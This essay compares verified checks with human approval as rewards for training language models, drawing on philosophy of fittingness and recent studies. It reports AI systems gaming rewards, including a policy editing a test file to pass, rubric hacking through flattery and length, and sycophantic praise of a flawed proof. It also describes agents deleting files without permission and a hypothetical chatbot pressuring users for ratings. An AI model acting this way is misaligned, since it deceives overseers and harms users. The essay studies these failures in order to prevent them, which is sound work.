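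Human raters would add *hindsight bias*, which Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated in 1975. People who know how something turned out overestimate how likely it would have seemed to people who didn't know. This differs from outcome bias, which affects ratings even when the rater knows the probabilities. Hindsight bias matters more when raters judge whether an adviser was careful or honest than when they report only how satisfied they are, as the participants in the shopping study did. If an adviser correctly warns that 10% of a certain television model break within a year, a customer whose television breaks may decide that the adviser should have known it would break. Training on such judgements could teach a policy to exaggerate every risk. A trainer can reduce the problem by asking for a rating of the advice before revealing the result.

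## Tasks in which the human response is part of success

The trainer wants to know whether shopping advice led a customer to a suitable television, and her rating, whether immediate or in hindsight, is only a sign of that. But if a comedian asks a model for an opening line that will make the audience laugh, their laughter is the result the comedian asked for, not just a sign of it.

### Evidence, success and permission

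Suppose a model writes a proof and a mathematician approves it. Her approval is *evidence* of success. The proof was valid or invalid before she read it, and if someone finds a gap next year, her approval will have been mistaken.

The audience's response is part of what it means for the comedian's line to succeed. A reward of 1 for laughter and 0 for silence is a verified reward, because it depends on an observed result, which a microphone can record, and not on a rater's opinion. It is also fact-relative, because a line gets 0 if the room stays silent, even if any sensible writer would have expected it to work. So the pairing of approval with the evidence-relative standard does not hold here. As with other fact-relative rewards, the policy still has to choose using the evidence it has, which here is mainly the prompt's description of the audience.

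A small change to the goal can make the human response evidence of success rather than success itself. If the comedian wants people to be amused, laughter is only evidence, because people also laugh out of politeness. A paid rater who marks the line "funny" at her desk may be predicting how a room of strangers will respond, and she can be wrong. In many tasks, the response is one of several requirements. For example, a letter of condolence should console its reader and get the dead man's name right.

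Suppose an agent has to free up storage and asks the owner of some old files whether it may delete them, and she agrees. Her agreement gives the agent *permission*, which makes it acceptable to delete files that it would otherwise have been wrong to delete, even if doing so turned out well. Her agreement doesn't show that deleting them is wise, nor does it complete the task, which succeeds when there is more free space. The agent in Gray Swan's tests that deleted another team's file did not have permission. Permission has to come before the act, from someone entitled to give it, and it covers only what that person agreed to. If the agent told the owner that the files were copies when they were the originals, her agreement is worth very little.

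A reward for satisfaction doesn't measure whether the owner gave permission. Suppose 95% of owners are content when they find that an agent has deleted their old files without asking. If the agent asks first, 20% refuse, some purely out of caution, and the unfinished task earns nothing. Deleting without asking then earns 0.95 on average and asking earns at most 0.80, so training teaches the agent not to ask. But whether an owner agreed is a fact that a program can check in a log, so a trainer can make permission a condition of getting any reward.

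### Reactions that get their object right

People sometimes laugh at things that aren't funny. Patridge and Jordan (2017), in *Fitting Attitude Theory and the Normativity of Jokes*, imagine Jerry Seinfeld holding a loaded pistol to Sarah Silverman's head and ordering her to be amused. The threat gives her some reason to be amused, but it has no bearing on whether Seinfeld is being funny. On their view, a joke is funny just when it gives people sufficient reason *of the right kind* for amusement. A chatbot that tells users its makers will delete it unless it gets five stars also gives them the wrong kind of reason for a high rating.

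Philosophers call a reaction *fitting* when its object merits it. McHugh, in *Attitudes and the Normativity of Fittingness*, describes a fitting attitude as one that gets things right about its object, as when someone admires the admirable. He distinguishes this from following the rules of an activity, such as playing the right notes of a Mozart sonata in the right order. People correctly play many works that don't merit being played. A program that counts the words in a poem tests only whether the poem follows a rule.

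Fittingness has a fact-relative and an evidence-relative reading. According to Blatter's *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear* (2025), philosophers usually call fear *fitting* if there is a real danger and *warranted* if the person has good reason to think there is. Someone who falsely believes, through no fault of her own, that she has won the lottery feels joy that is warranted but doesn't fit. If a hiker walks past a wild boar hidden in the bushes, fear would fit, but nothing she can see warrants it. In *The Subtleties of Fit*, Achs and Na'aman call the two readings objective and subjective fit, and treat the objective one as more basic.

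Whether the fact-relative or the evidence-relative reading applies may depend on the reaction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* points out that a person can be blameworthy without anyone knowing it, but that a claim's credibility seems to depend on the evidence someone has. Raters who mark a false answer as credible may therefore be using the word correctly.

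Blatter argues, against the usual account of warrant, that a reaction can be warranted even when you don't have good reason to think it fitting. Suppose your broker calls to say that the stock market has crashed, and your phone dies before you can ask about your own shares. You are afraid that you have lost everything. But you know that your money is already either lost or safe, so there is no longer a real chance of losing it. If fear fits only a real chance of harm, you know that your fear doesn't fit, yet it is clearly warranted. Jill's choice of drug B has the same structure. Her evidence supports B even though she knows that it isn't the best option, so an evidence-relative verdict is not always a guess at the fact-relative one.

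Even a very funny joke doesn't merit laughter from everyone or for ever. Achs and Na'aman describe a woman who is still chortling at a colleague's quip a month later, which no quip deserves. Patridge and Jordan argue that reasons for amusement make laughing reasonable without making it a mistake not to laugh, so people can have different senses of humour without anyone being at fault. A rater who rejects a valid proof has made an error, but a rater who is unmoved by slapstick may not have. If a trainer averages ratings of jokes as though all disagreement were noise, the policy can learn to write for nobody in particular. Here is an invented example with two groups of equal size:

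| Joke | Amuses fans of dry humour | Amuses fans of slapstick | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Slapstick | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Mild pun | 55% | 55% | 55% |

A policy does best with the pun when it has no information about which group it is writing for. If the prompt describes the audience, the policy can amuse 90% of either group.

### A false answer that pleases

A student asks a model to check her proof, which has a fatal gap. The model tells her that the proof is correct and elegant, and she is delighted because she thinks she has proved the theorem. A reward based on her delight gives this answer the highest score, even though her delight is misplaced.

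Her delight may still be warranted on her own evidence if she has no reason to distrust the model. What she likes therefore differs from what merits liking on the fact-relative reading, but may not on the evidence-relative reading. This is one reason careful raters can still reward sycophancy. If the model noticed the gap, it had evidence that she lacked, and her delight isn't warranted on that evidence.

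Delight in flattery can be fitting. If she had asked for an absurdly grand speech in praise of her cat, her delight would be fitting even if every claim in the speech were false, because she would know she was enjoying an exaggeration.

For the proof, a trainer could reward pleasure only when it comes from an accurate answer. Let $c$ be 1 if the answer is accurate and 0 if not, and let $h$ be 1 if the user is pleased and 0 if not. Under the reward $c + h$, a pleasing falsehood earns 1, the same as an unwelcome truth. The trainer could instead use

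$$R = c\,(1 + h)$$

The falsehood now earns 0, the unwelcome truth 1, and a truth the model puts kindly 2. The remedy requires a separate check for $c$. An accuracy check won't work for a joke, because the trainer would need to check whether the joke merits amusement.

It also matters whether a reaction is useful or morally good. Blatter sets these questions aside, but a reaction that doesn't fit can still be either. Suppose a widow asks a model whether she could have saved her husband by calling the doctor sooner. She could have, but a false "no" would bring her relief. Some people would want the model to give her that relief even though it wouldn't fit.

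### What approval shows about moral questions

There is no agreed way to check whether it is right to tell the widow the truth. Parfit's definitions don't provide one, because he takes the ordinary sense of "wrong" as given. Two people who know everything about the husband's illness can still disagree about what to tell her. So anyone who calls a reward for moral answers fact-relative first has to say what would make such an answer right.

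An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on fitting attitudes compares a tennis ball's shape with its colour. The ball is round regardless of how anyone sees it, but whether it is yellow depends partly on how human colour vision works. Philosophers disagree about whether wrongness is more like shape, more like colour, or not a property of acts at all.

For a robust *moral realist*, "Murder is wrong" is true or false whatever anyone thinks, just as an object's shape doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. "Ground truth" then has its ordinary meaning, and a rater's approval is evidence of it, as a mathematician's approval is evidence that a proof is valid. But the trainer has no answer key for testing the raters. Evolutionary debunking arguments add to this difficulty, because if natural selection shaped our moral intuitions by favoring those that helped our ancestors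 reproduce, it would be a coincidence if they also matched independent moral truths. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that such arguments create problems even for stating what it would mean to align AI with human values. A realist can reply that people have often corrected their intuitions by reasoning, and that raters' approval is better evidence when they know the facts, have heard both sides and have nothing to gain.

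Defenders of *response-dependent* value think wrongness is more like colour. In the simplest version, an act is wrong if normal people in standard conditions would disapprove of it, so ground truth consists of how people would respond in those conditions. We judge colours in daylight, and the moral equivalent may be knowing all the facts and reflecting on them properly. A hurried rater isn't in those conditions, so her approval is only evidence of what she would approve of if she were, and isn't part of success in the way laughter is for a joke. Fitting-attitude theorists hold that even normal people in standard conditions can be wrong, because what counts is what *merits* approval. On their view there can still be a moral truth, but the result of a survey wouldn't be correct by definition, even in ideal conditions.

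*Expressivists* think that moral claims express attitudes instead of describing facts. A. J. Ayer's version, emotivism, treats "murder is wrong" as an expression of feeling. On this view, a rater's approval shows her attitude. She may be mistaken about the husband's illness, but there is no further moral fact for her to miss, so "moral ground truth" has no meaning. Later expressivists such as Simon Blackburn want to keep the words "true" and "mistaken". Roughly, to say it is true that cruelty is wrong is to condemn cruelty again. Blackburn can therefore say that a rater got a moral question wrong, but he is then taking a moral stand himself, as is a trainer who writes an answer key.

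LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, conclude that nobody can build a benchmark for how ethical an AI system is. They argue that a benchmark needs a ground truth, and that there isn't one if moral realism is false. That doesn't follow, because on a response-dependent view people can know moral truths much as they know that a ball is yellow. They also argue that no data set could cover the endless rare situations a system may meet. Unit tests have the same limitation, and programmers still find them useful.

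The criticism of surveys in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) is more convincing. The Moral Machine experiment asked people online whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The average response is a sociological fact about the participants, and it doesn't follow that cars ought to behave as a system trained to match it would. The paper accepts the reply that if there are no objective moral facts, social acceptability is the closest thing to ethics that anyone can measure, but objects that researchers often seem to believe they are measuring the moral facts themselves.

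Without settling any of this, a trainer can check whether a model predicts the judgements a given population would make, or whether it derives a judgement validly from a given moral theory. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) distinguish these two tasks in *Position*. A model can do either without the other. Suppose the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Some forms of utilitarianism recommend pushing him, while most people say they wouldn't. "Push him", with a valid utilitarian argument, passes the second check and fails the first. The second check would be a verified reward for working out what follows *if* the theory is true. Kierans and colleagues add that the field has no shared data on what each theory implies, so benchmark developers each make up their own.

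Consistency is another imperfect substitute for a ground truth. A model that changes its verdict when someone reorders the options must be wrong at least once, but a model can also be consistently wrong. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a small model, Gemma-4 4B, trained on moral dilemmas from classical literature and judged its own arguments in a tournament. It became more decisive and more consistent under reordering, but also more willing to accept a user's framing of a personal conflict and less accurate at interpreting fables.

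Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object that developers often use human feedback to make systems moral without asking whether that feedback is suitable. They discuss an earlier model problem, "Cake or Death", in which an agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. It can ask a companion, whose answer reveals the true rewards. The best policy is to ask first and then do whatever the companion says is ethical. This can mean killing the three people, because the designers stipulated that doing so is the morally best act in one of the two possible situations. The companion is perfect evidence of this stipulated truth, but human raters are not guaranteed to be right about what is ethical.

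Knoks and Slavkovik also point out that a single reward can represent only one way for an act to be good. Someone who breaks a dinner promise to save a drowning child has done the right thing and still has a reason to apologize, but a single total reward doesn't show that the promise counted for anything.

Training on approval might influence a model's metaethical views. A forum post, *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, suggests that alignment training could push a model towards a strong form of moral anti-realism, because that view is the easiest to combine with certainty about following humans. This is speculation, but it is a reason not to treat a trained model's opinions on metaethics as independent evidence. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith expects AI systems to face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them. Human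 approval would be weak evidence on those questions, even for a realist.

### Paid raters and the real audience

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that the paid annotators who usually supply approval rewards may not share the priorities of everyday users. How much this matters depends on what the approval is for. A trainer who wants evidence that a proof is correct should ask a mathematician, whoever the proof is for. A joke succeeds by amusing its audience, so an annotator's reaction is only a proxy for theirs. Permission to delete files has to come from their owner or someone acting for the owner, and approval from any number of annotators can't substitute for it.

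Han and colleagues at Meta responded by training on real users' reactions. Users of the company's chatbot can add a heart to a reply, though they do so for only about one reply in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts. They then used it, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train a version of Llama 3, and tested each resulting model on at least a million live prompts.

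| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The increases were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a pleasant response is often much of what the user wants. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone.

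Hearts were still only a proxy for satisfaction, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. Users tend to give them at the end of a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model trained most heavily on hearts learned to say goodbye too often, and in one conversation it did so repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users seldom give hearts to refusals. Filtering out such examples hardly helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to counteract their effect.

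The helpfulness score came from a model trained on annotators' preferences, so someone who distrusts annotators could discount the 16% drop. The repeated goodbyes are harder to dismiss, since few users want them in the middle of a conversation. Annotators can also notice faults that the audience can't. The answer was meant for the student with the flawed proof, but she was badly placed to judge it.

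Han and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of rater by optimizing for hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, instead of adding the two scores as they did. They expect this would still let the model say goodbye to a user who is leaving, but they have not yet tried it.

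## Which kinds of task each standard can serve

A trainer choosing between a check and human approval needs to know what can be observed about the task in each case. A check works if the result of the policy's answer can be observed soon enough to use in training, and if the cost and risk are low enough for the policy to try bad answers as well as good ones. The property it tests must also be close to the goal, and stay close once the policy has learned to score well on it.

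Human approval works if raters can see what matters about an answer, can judge it well and are hard to mislead. A rater who judges ordinary answers well may still misjudge answers that a policy has adapted to her. When her response is part of what makes an answer succeed, as laughter is for a joke, the trainer mainly has to find the right audience.

| Task | What a check can observe | What raters can judge | Best main signal |
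|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical answer | the answer, at once and almost for free | little, unless they can work it out | answer key |
| Formal proof | every step | whether the formal statement is the intended one | proof checker, once a person has approved the statement |
| Software repair | behaviour on the chosen tests | whether the code is readable and the change sensible | tests plus expert review |
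| Forecast | the outcome, after a wait | whether the reasoning is plausible | score based on many outcomes |
| Medical advice | results that are slow, noisy and risky to collect | a good deal, if they are doctors who see the records | expert ratings, with checks on the facts |
| Story | length and format | whether they enjoyed it | the intended readers' reactions |
| Irreversible action | the real result, but too late | the plan, before anyone carries it out | informed approval beforehand, plus trials on a copy |

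### Sums, proofs and software

A sum meets every condition for a verified reward. Human approval adds almost nothing, because a rater who can't do the sum can judge only whether the working looks right, and a rater who can do it gives the same verdict as the automatic check, but more slowly.

A formal proof task needs human judgement only once, to approve the formal statement. A proof checker can then test any number of attempted proofs. If the policy didn't write the statement, it can't mislead the person who approves it. TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned through "continual interaction with a formal proving system" and earned a medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad.

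Software repair meets the first conditions but often fails the last. Tests are quick and safe to run, but a programmer also wants a readable fix that leaves the rest of the program alone. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 22,000 faulty programs with a reward for passing the tests. The model learned to rewrite the programs from scratch, despite instructions not to. Any reviewer would notice that, but reviewers are worse at noticing bugs that appear only on unusual inputs. Tests and reviews catch different faults, so they are useful together.

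### Forecasts

Nobody can check a forecast when the policy makes it, but the outcome eventually becomes known. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) places forecasting in a "gray zone of verifiability" and compares two ways of scoring it. Suppose the policy forecasts whether a fair die will land on six. The trainer can score the forecast against the outcome, recorded as 1 or 0, which is a fact-relative standard. The trainer can instead score it against the true probability of 1/6, which is an evidence-relative standard because 1/6 is what the evidence supports before the roll.

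Outcomes are noisy. A common reward for a forecast $p$ of an outcome $y$ is one minus the Brier score:

$$r = 1 - (p - y)^2$$

A forecast of 1/6 that a die will show six scores 0.97 if it shows another number and 0.31 if it shows six. A forecast of 0 scores 1 or 0 in the same cases. The overconfident forecast scores higher five times out of six, but its average is lower (0.83 against 0.86). Over many questions, training should favour the forecast with the higher average. But standard GRPO can discard the sizes of the differences in score, as in the drug example, and it would then push a policy split evenly between these two forecasts towards 0.

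To test how much the noise matters, Levy took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage chance. The model was told only whether an event with that chance had happened. In one run it ended up closer to a model trained on the true answers, and in another it ended up closer to a model rewarded only for formatting.

Outside games of chance, nobody knows the true probability of an event, so Levy trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on prices for 512 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. If a contract that pays a dollar when an event happens costs 30 cents, the traders' evidence suggests a probability of about 30%. The trained model's predictions were closer to market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but the test favoured the trained model because it had learned to match the same kind of price. A policy trained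 on prices also learns the traders' mistakes.

Other projects train on outcomes. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model that matched or surpassed OpenAI's o1 in accuracy and was better calibrated. In a trading simulation, they estimated that its bets would have returned more than 10%. They gave the model headlines collected in advance. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained an open model on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions and tested it on 265 later ones. They let the model search for its own evidence during training, with filters to block anything published after each question's cut-off date. The table gives the average squared error, so lower is better. The 104 undecided questions are those to which the market had given a probability between 30% and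 70%.

| Forecaster | All test questions | Undecided questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.254 | 0.274 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.256 | 0.281 |
| Always "50%" | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Market price | 0.189 | 0.232 |

The trained model narrowly beat Opus 4.5 and beat three other models from Anthropic and Google by wider margins. But someone who answered "50%" every time would have outscored all five. The test was hard because the researchers hid the market price from the models and left out questions whose market price implied a nearly certain outcome. Even so, these scores are weak evidence that the models can tell likely events from unlikely ones.

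Calibration improved more clearly, with the average error falling from 0.185 to 0.128. The untrained model had also failed to submit a forecast on 21% of questions, and after training it almost always submitted one. The reward favored this because submitting no forecast earned 0.55, while a forecast of 50%, which expresses complete ignorance, always earned 0.75.

Scoring forecasts by outcomes can make sensible caution look like a fault. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model that forecast returns better than every leading model it tested. One motivation was that existing models typically predicted price movements only 14% to 44% as large as the real ones. But if most of a movement is unforeseeable, a good forecast should be much smaller than the movement. For example, if a bet wins or loses $10 on a fair coin toss, the best forecast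 of its return is zero, even though the actual return will be a $10 gain or loss.

Time limits training on forecasts more than the supply of questions does. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) generates questions from daily news on a large scale. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) had a model write questions that would resolve within three to seven days. Before reinforcement learning, it also trained a model to imitate worked forecasts, selected without regard to whether they turned out right. That keeps lucky guesses from counting as good examples. But a question about 2040 gives no reward until 2040, and skill at week-long forecasts may not extend that far.

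### Medical advice and stories

Medical outcomes are slow to appear and depend so heavily on chance that finding the better of two similar treatments can take hundreds of patients. A policy that learned from real outcomes would have to give some of those patients the worse advice.

Trainers can check something easier, such as answers to exam questions or predictions on old records, but the property they check is then further from the goal. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Doctors who can see a patient's records are therefore a better main source of reward for medical advice, though checks can still catch a wrong dose or an invented study. Simulated results can also help, to the extent that the simulator is medically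 accurate.

Almost nothing in a story can be verified, but readers know whether they enjoyed it. Rating stories one at a time can still miss a fault in the collection as a whole. Damani and colleagues trained a model to write stories that a judging model preferred to human ones. More than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories. Each ominous story may have deserved its rating, but someone who read ten of the model's stories would soon tire of the repeated tone.

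### Actions that nobody can undo

A check can detect that an agent has deleted a company's only backup, but only after the data is lost. In training, an agent can often act on a copy of the system, which the trainer restores afterwards. But rare disasters take many runs to find. If an action destroys data once in 1,000 runs, the trainer needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. The copy may also lack whatever makes the real case dangerous, such as another team that is still using the files.

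Someone therefore has to judge the real action beforehand, on the evidence available then. The agent also needs the owner's permission. If a mistake would do far more harm than success would do good, the agent is in Jill's position and should usually take the safe option.

People may disagree about which plan is better. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, studied plans for repairing harm that an agent had already done, such as installing malicious software. Annotators compared 1,130 pairs of plans. Two people rated 130 of the pairs, and their agreement was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Annotators generally favoured quick, narrowly targeted plans over thorough ones.

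Their judgements still carried useful information. The researchers trained a reward model on the comparisons and used it to choose among an agent's candidate plans. In a separate human evaluation, the resulting recoveries beat those of a rubric-based method by 45 Elo points and those of the unaided agent by 120, which means people would prefer them about 56% and 67% of the time. But a comparison of written plans can't establish whether a quick plan would have left some of the malicious software in place.

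### Scoring with a rubric

A *rubric* brings some of the discipline of a check to tasks that have no answer key. Someone, or a model, writes criteria for each prompt and gives each a weight. A judging model then decides which criteria an answer meets. In the simplest version, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge thinks the answer meets it and 0 if not.

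Suppose a patient who takes blood thinners asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. A rubric might give 5 points for warning about bleeding, 3 for suggesting a pharmacist and 2 for naming an alternative. An answer that leaves out only the pharmacist gets a reward of 0.7. An answer that does all three but also recommends a dangerous dose gets 1, because no criterion covers the dose.

Such a reward can fail because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves something out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models then graded the same answers against the same rubrics.

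Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the policy had newly satisfied according to the training judge and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three leading models rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

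By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the policy's apparent improvement came from credit it hadn't earned. Before training, this judge had wrongly given credit in only about 10% of its verdicts on medical answers. On HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended.

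Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, but the weak judge made them about seven times as often. They accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, read in claims that the answers never made, or gave credit for just mentioning the right topic.

A better judge can't fix an incomplete rubric. When the three leading models used the medical rubrics, they chose the answers of the policy trained with the strong judge over the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, they chose the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. Training had raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

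The rubrics' weights may explain this, since about 90% of the total weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% depended on its being correct or leaving something out. A rubric's writer can list the facts an answer should include, but not every way it could mislead. Longer answers with more claims therefore scored better, and they also contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational and that they ran each set-up only once. The judges without rubrics were also models, so their preference for the untrained model could partly reflect a bias against long answers.

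Rubrics also fail much as raters do. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and excessive length among the tricks that policies learn from rubric rewards. To detect such tricks, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades each test answer with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and tracks how often only the training judge gives credit. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They measured how likely the policy was, without the rubric, to produce the answers it writes when given the rubric. This measure stopped improving at about the same time as the policy's real quality, even though the weak judge's scores kept rising.

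### Combining a check with a preference

The simplest combination gives each task its own signal. StepFun's *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes training a text-and-image model this way for 1,400 rounds. The model earned verified rewards on tasks with reliably checkable answers, and on the rest it earned rewards from preference models, with added constraints.

Many tasks need both signals at once. Adding them together is risky, as with the student who wanted praise for her flawed proof, because enough approval can outweigh a wrong answer. *G3PO*, a method from Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), ranks the answers in each group by correctness first and uses a reward model's score for the reasoning only to order answers with the same verdict. An answer with rank $\rho$ in a group of $G$ gets the advantage

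$$A = 2 - (\rho - 1)\frac{4}{G - 1}$$

Here are four invented answers. The fourth column is a weighted sum of the check (20%) and the reasoning score (80%).

| Answer | Check | Reasoning score | Weighted sum | G3PO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and clear | 1 | 0.6 | 0.68 | +2 |
| Right but muddled | 1 | 0.2 | 0.36 | +0.67 |
| Wrong but persuasive | 0 | 0.9 | 0.72 | −0.67 |
| Wrong and muddled | 0 | 0.1 | 0.08 | −2 |

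The weighted sum ranks the persuasive wrong answer first, whereas under G3PO no wrong answer can outrank a right one. Pronesti and colleagues compared the methods on seven mathematics tests, using a 7-billion-parameter model that averaged 28.0% before training.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Check alone | 37.4% |
| Reasoning score alone | 36.4% |
| Weighted sum, check 20% | 36.0% |
| Weighted sum, check 50% | 37.5% |
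| Weighted sum, check 80% | 39.5% |
| G3PO | 42.1% |

On medical exam questions, G3PO averaged 65.2%, and training on the check alone averaged 62.7%. Pronesti and colleagues credit the gains to the strict priority G3PO gives correctness. That can't be the whole explanation, because when the check makes up 80% of the reward, a right answer earns at least 0.8 and a wrong one at most 0.2, so every right answer still outranks every wrong one. Yet accuracy with that reward was 2.6 points lower than with G3PO. The even spacing of G3PO's advantages may have helped, or the difference may be partly chance, since each mathematics result comes from a single run.

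Under this formula, ranking can reinforce wrong answers. If only one answer in eight is right, the three wrong answers with the best reasoning scores still get positive advantages, so training makes them more probable. If all eight are wrong, the reasoning score alone determines their ranking. Ranking also doesn't correct the verifier's errors, as Pronesti and colleagues acknowledge, because no reasoning score can make up for the verifier rejecting a right answer.

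G3PO limited the damage from reward hacking but did not prevent it. When the researchers trained for three times as long, the average reasoning score rose from 0.64 to 0.77 and answers became almost twice as long, while accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 78.1% to 77.6%. When they simply added the two rewards instead, the reasoning score rose to 0.91 and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 74.8%.

*HERO*, from Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, keeps some of the size of the reward model's preferences. It rescales the scores separately for accepted and rejected answers. If $u$ is an answer's position between the lowest score in its own set (0) and the highest (1), the reward is

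$$\hat r = \begin{cases} 1 - \beta + 2\beta u & \text{if the check accepts the answer} \\ -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if the check rejects it} \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both set to 0.1, accepted answers get rewards between 0.9 and 1.1, and rejected answers get rewards between −0.1 and 0.1. HERO then gives questions up to four times as much weight when the reward model's scores vary widely as when they barely differ.

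Tao and colleagues designed HERO for problems whose answers are hard to compare automatically. On 250 such problems, one strict program recognized only 10.1% of the correct answers. A reward model with a low threshold recognized 91.7% but also accepted 46.4% of the wrong ones. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model and had a judging model grade its answers to hard-to-check problems. It scored 66.3 when trained with HERO, 57.1 with the check alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone.

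HERO is appealing largely because it gives the policy something to learn from when the check rejects every answer in a group. But if training then divides by the standard deviation, the small range from −0.1 to 0.1 expands to full size. Differences between the reward model's scores for eight rejected answers could then change the policy about as much as a real difference between right and wrong answers.

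Damani and colleagues combine the check with human examples instead of human ratings. A second model, the *discriminator*, learns to tell human work from the policy's. The reward is

$$R = c\,D$$

where $c$ is 1 if the output passes the check and 0 if not, and $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote it. The discriminator keeps learning during training, so a habit that becomes suspiciously common in the policy's work starts to cost it reward.

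In software repair, this raised the share of correct fixes from 50% to 65%, and the changes stayed about as small as those people make. In story writing, the share of stories that a judging model rated better than human ones rose from 2% to 22%. Training on the judging model's verdicts alone scored slightly higher on that measure but produced much less varied stories.

One arithmetic task had a deliberately weak check, which the policy could pass by editing the test file. Trained on the check alone, the policy cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. An edited test reuses most of the usual words, so it adds little to the penalty. With the discriminator, cheating fell to 1% and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. This worked even though the examples came from another model and 10% of them also cheated. Adding the two rewards instead of multiplying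 them worked much worse on this task.

A drawback is that a correct answer unlike anything a person would write gets almost no reward. That suits bug fixes, which other programmers have to maintain, but in mathematics it could discourage new methods of proof.

### How far checks can reach

David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, expect learning from results to spread far beyond mathematics and code. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that AI systems should learn mainly from their own interactions with the world, with rewards based on what happens rather than what people expect to happen. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) introduces a talk in which Sutton presented the paper. In a lecture covered by Physics World, Silver said that supplying existing human knowledge doesn't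 explain how AI "can learn for itself to solve problems".

The argument for verified rewards is strongest on tasks that raters judge poorly. If people approve only what they already understand, a policy trained on their approval has no incentive to find something better that looks wrong to them. A measured result can show that the raters were mistaken.

One of their examples is a health agent that learns from whether a user's sleep improves. A wristband can measure sleep cheaply and by the next morning, so this measure meets most of the conditions for a check. But the user presumably wants to be rested and well, not just to record more hours, and a policy rewarded for hours might recommend sedatives. People have to use judgement to choose what to measure before training begins, and to notice later if the measure has gone wrong.

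*Experience Is More Than Reward* accepts that AI systems need signals from what actually happened, but argues that people also learn a great deal from one another through language. A doctor, for example, can learn that two drugs interact without losing a patient. *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a post on the Alignment Forum, raises a different objection. It predicts that an agent trained almost entirely by reinforcement will be ruthless. This argument applies less to current language models, which get most of their behaviour from predicting human text.

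In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but note that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks whose success is easy to verify. When they had leading agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

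Both sides could be right, because Silver and Sutton describe what a policy could learn if trainers found ways to observe more results, while Kapoor and colleagues describe what current systems can do. Forecasting supports Silver and Sutton, since it covers politics, business and sport, but a program can still score its outcomes. Research is harder to score, because a paper's value may take years to appear. The reviewers' verdicts were a form of approval, though from experts well placed to give it.

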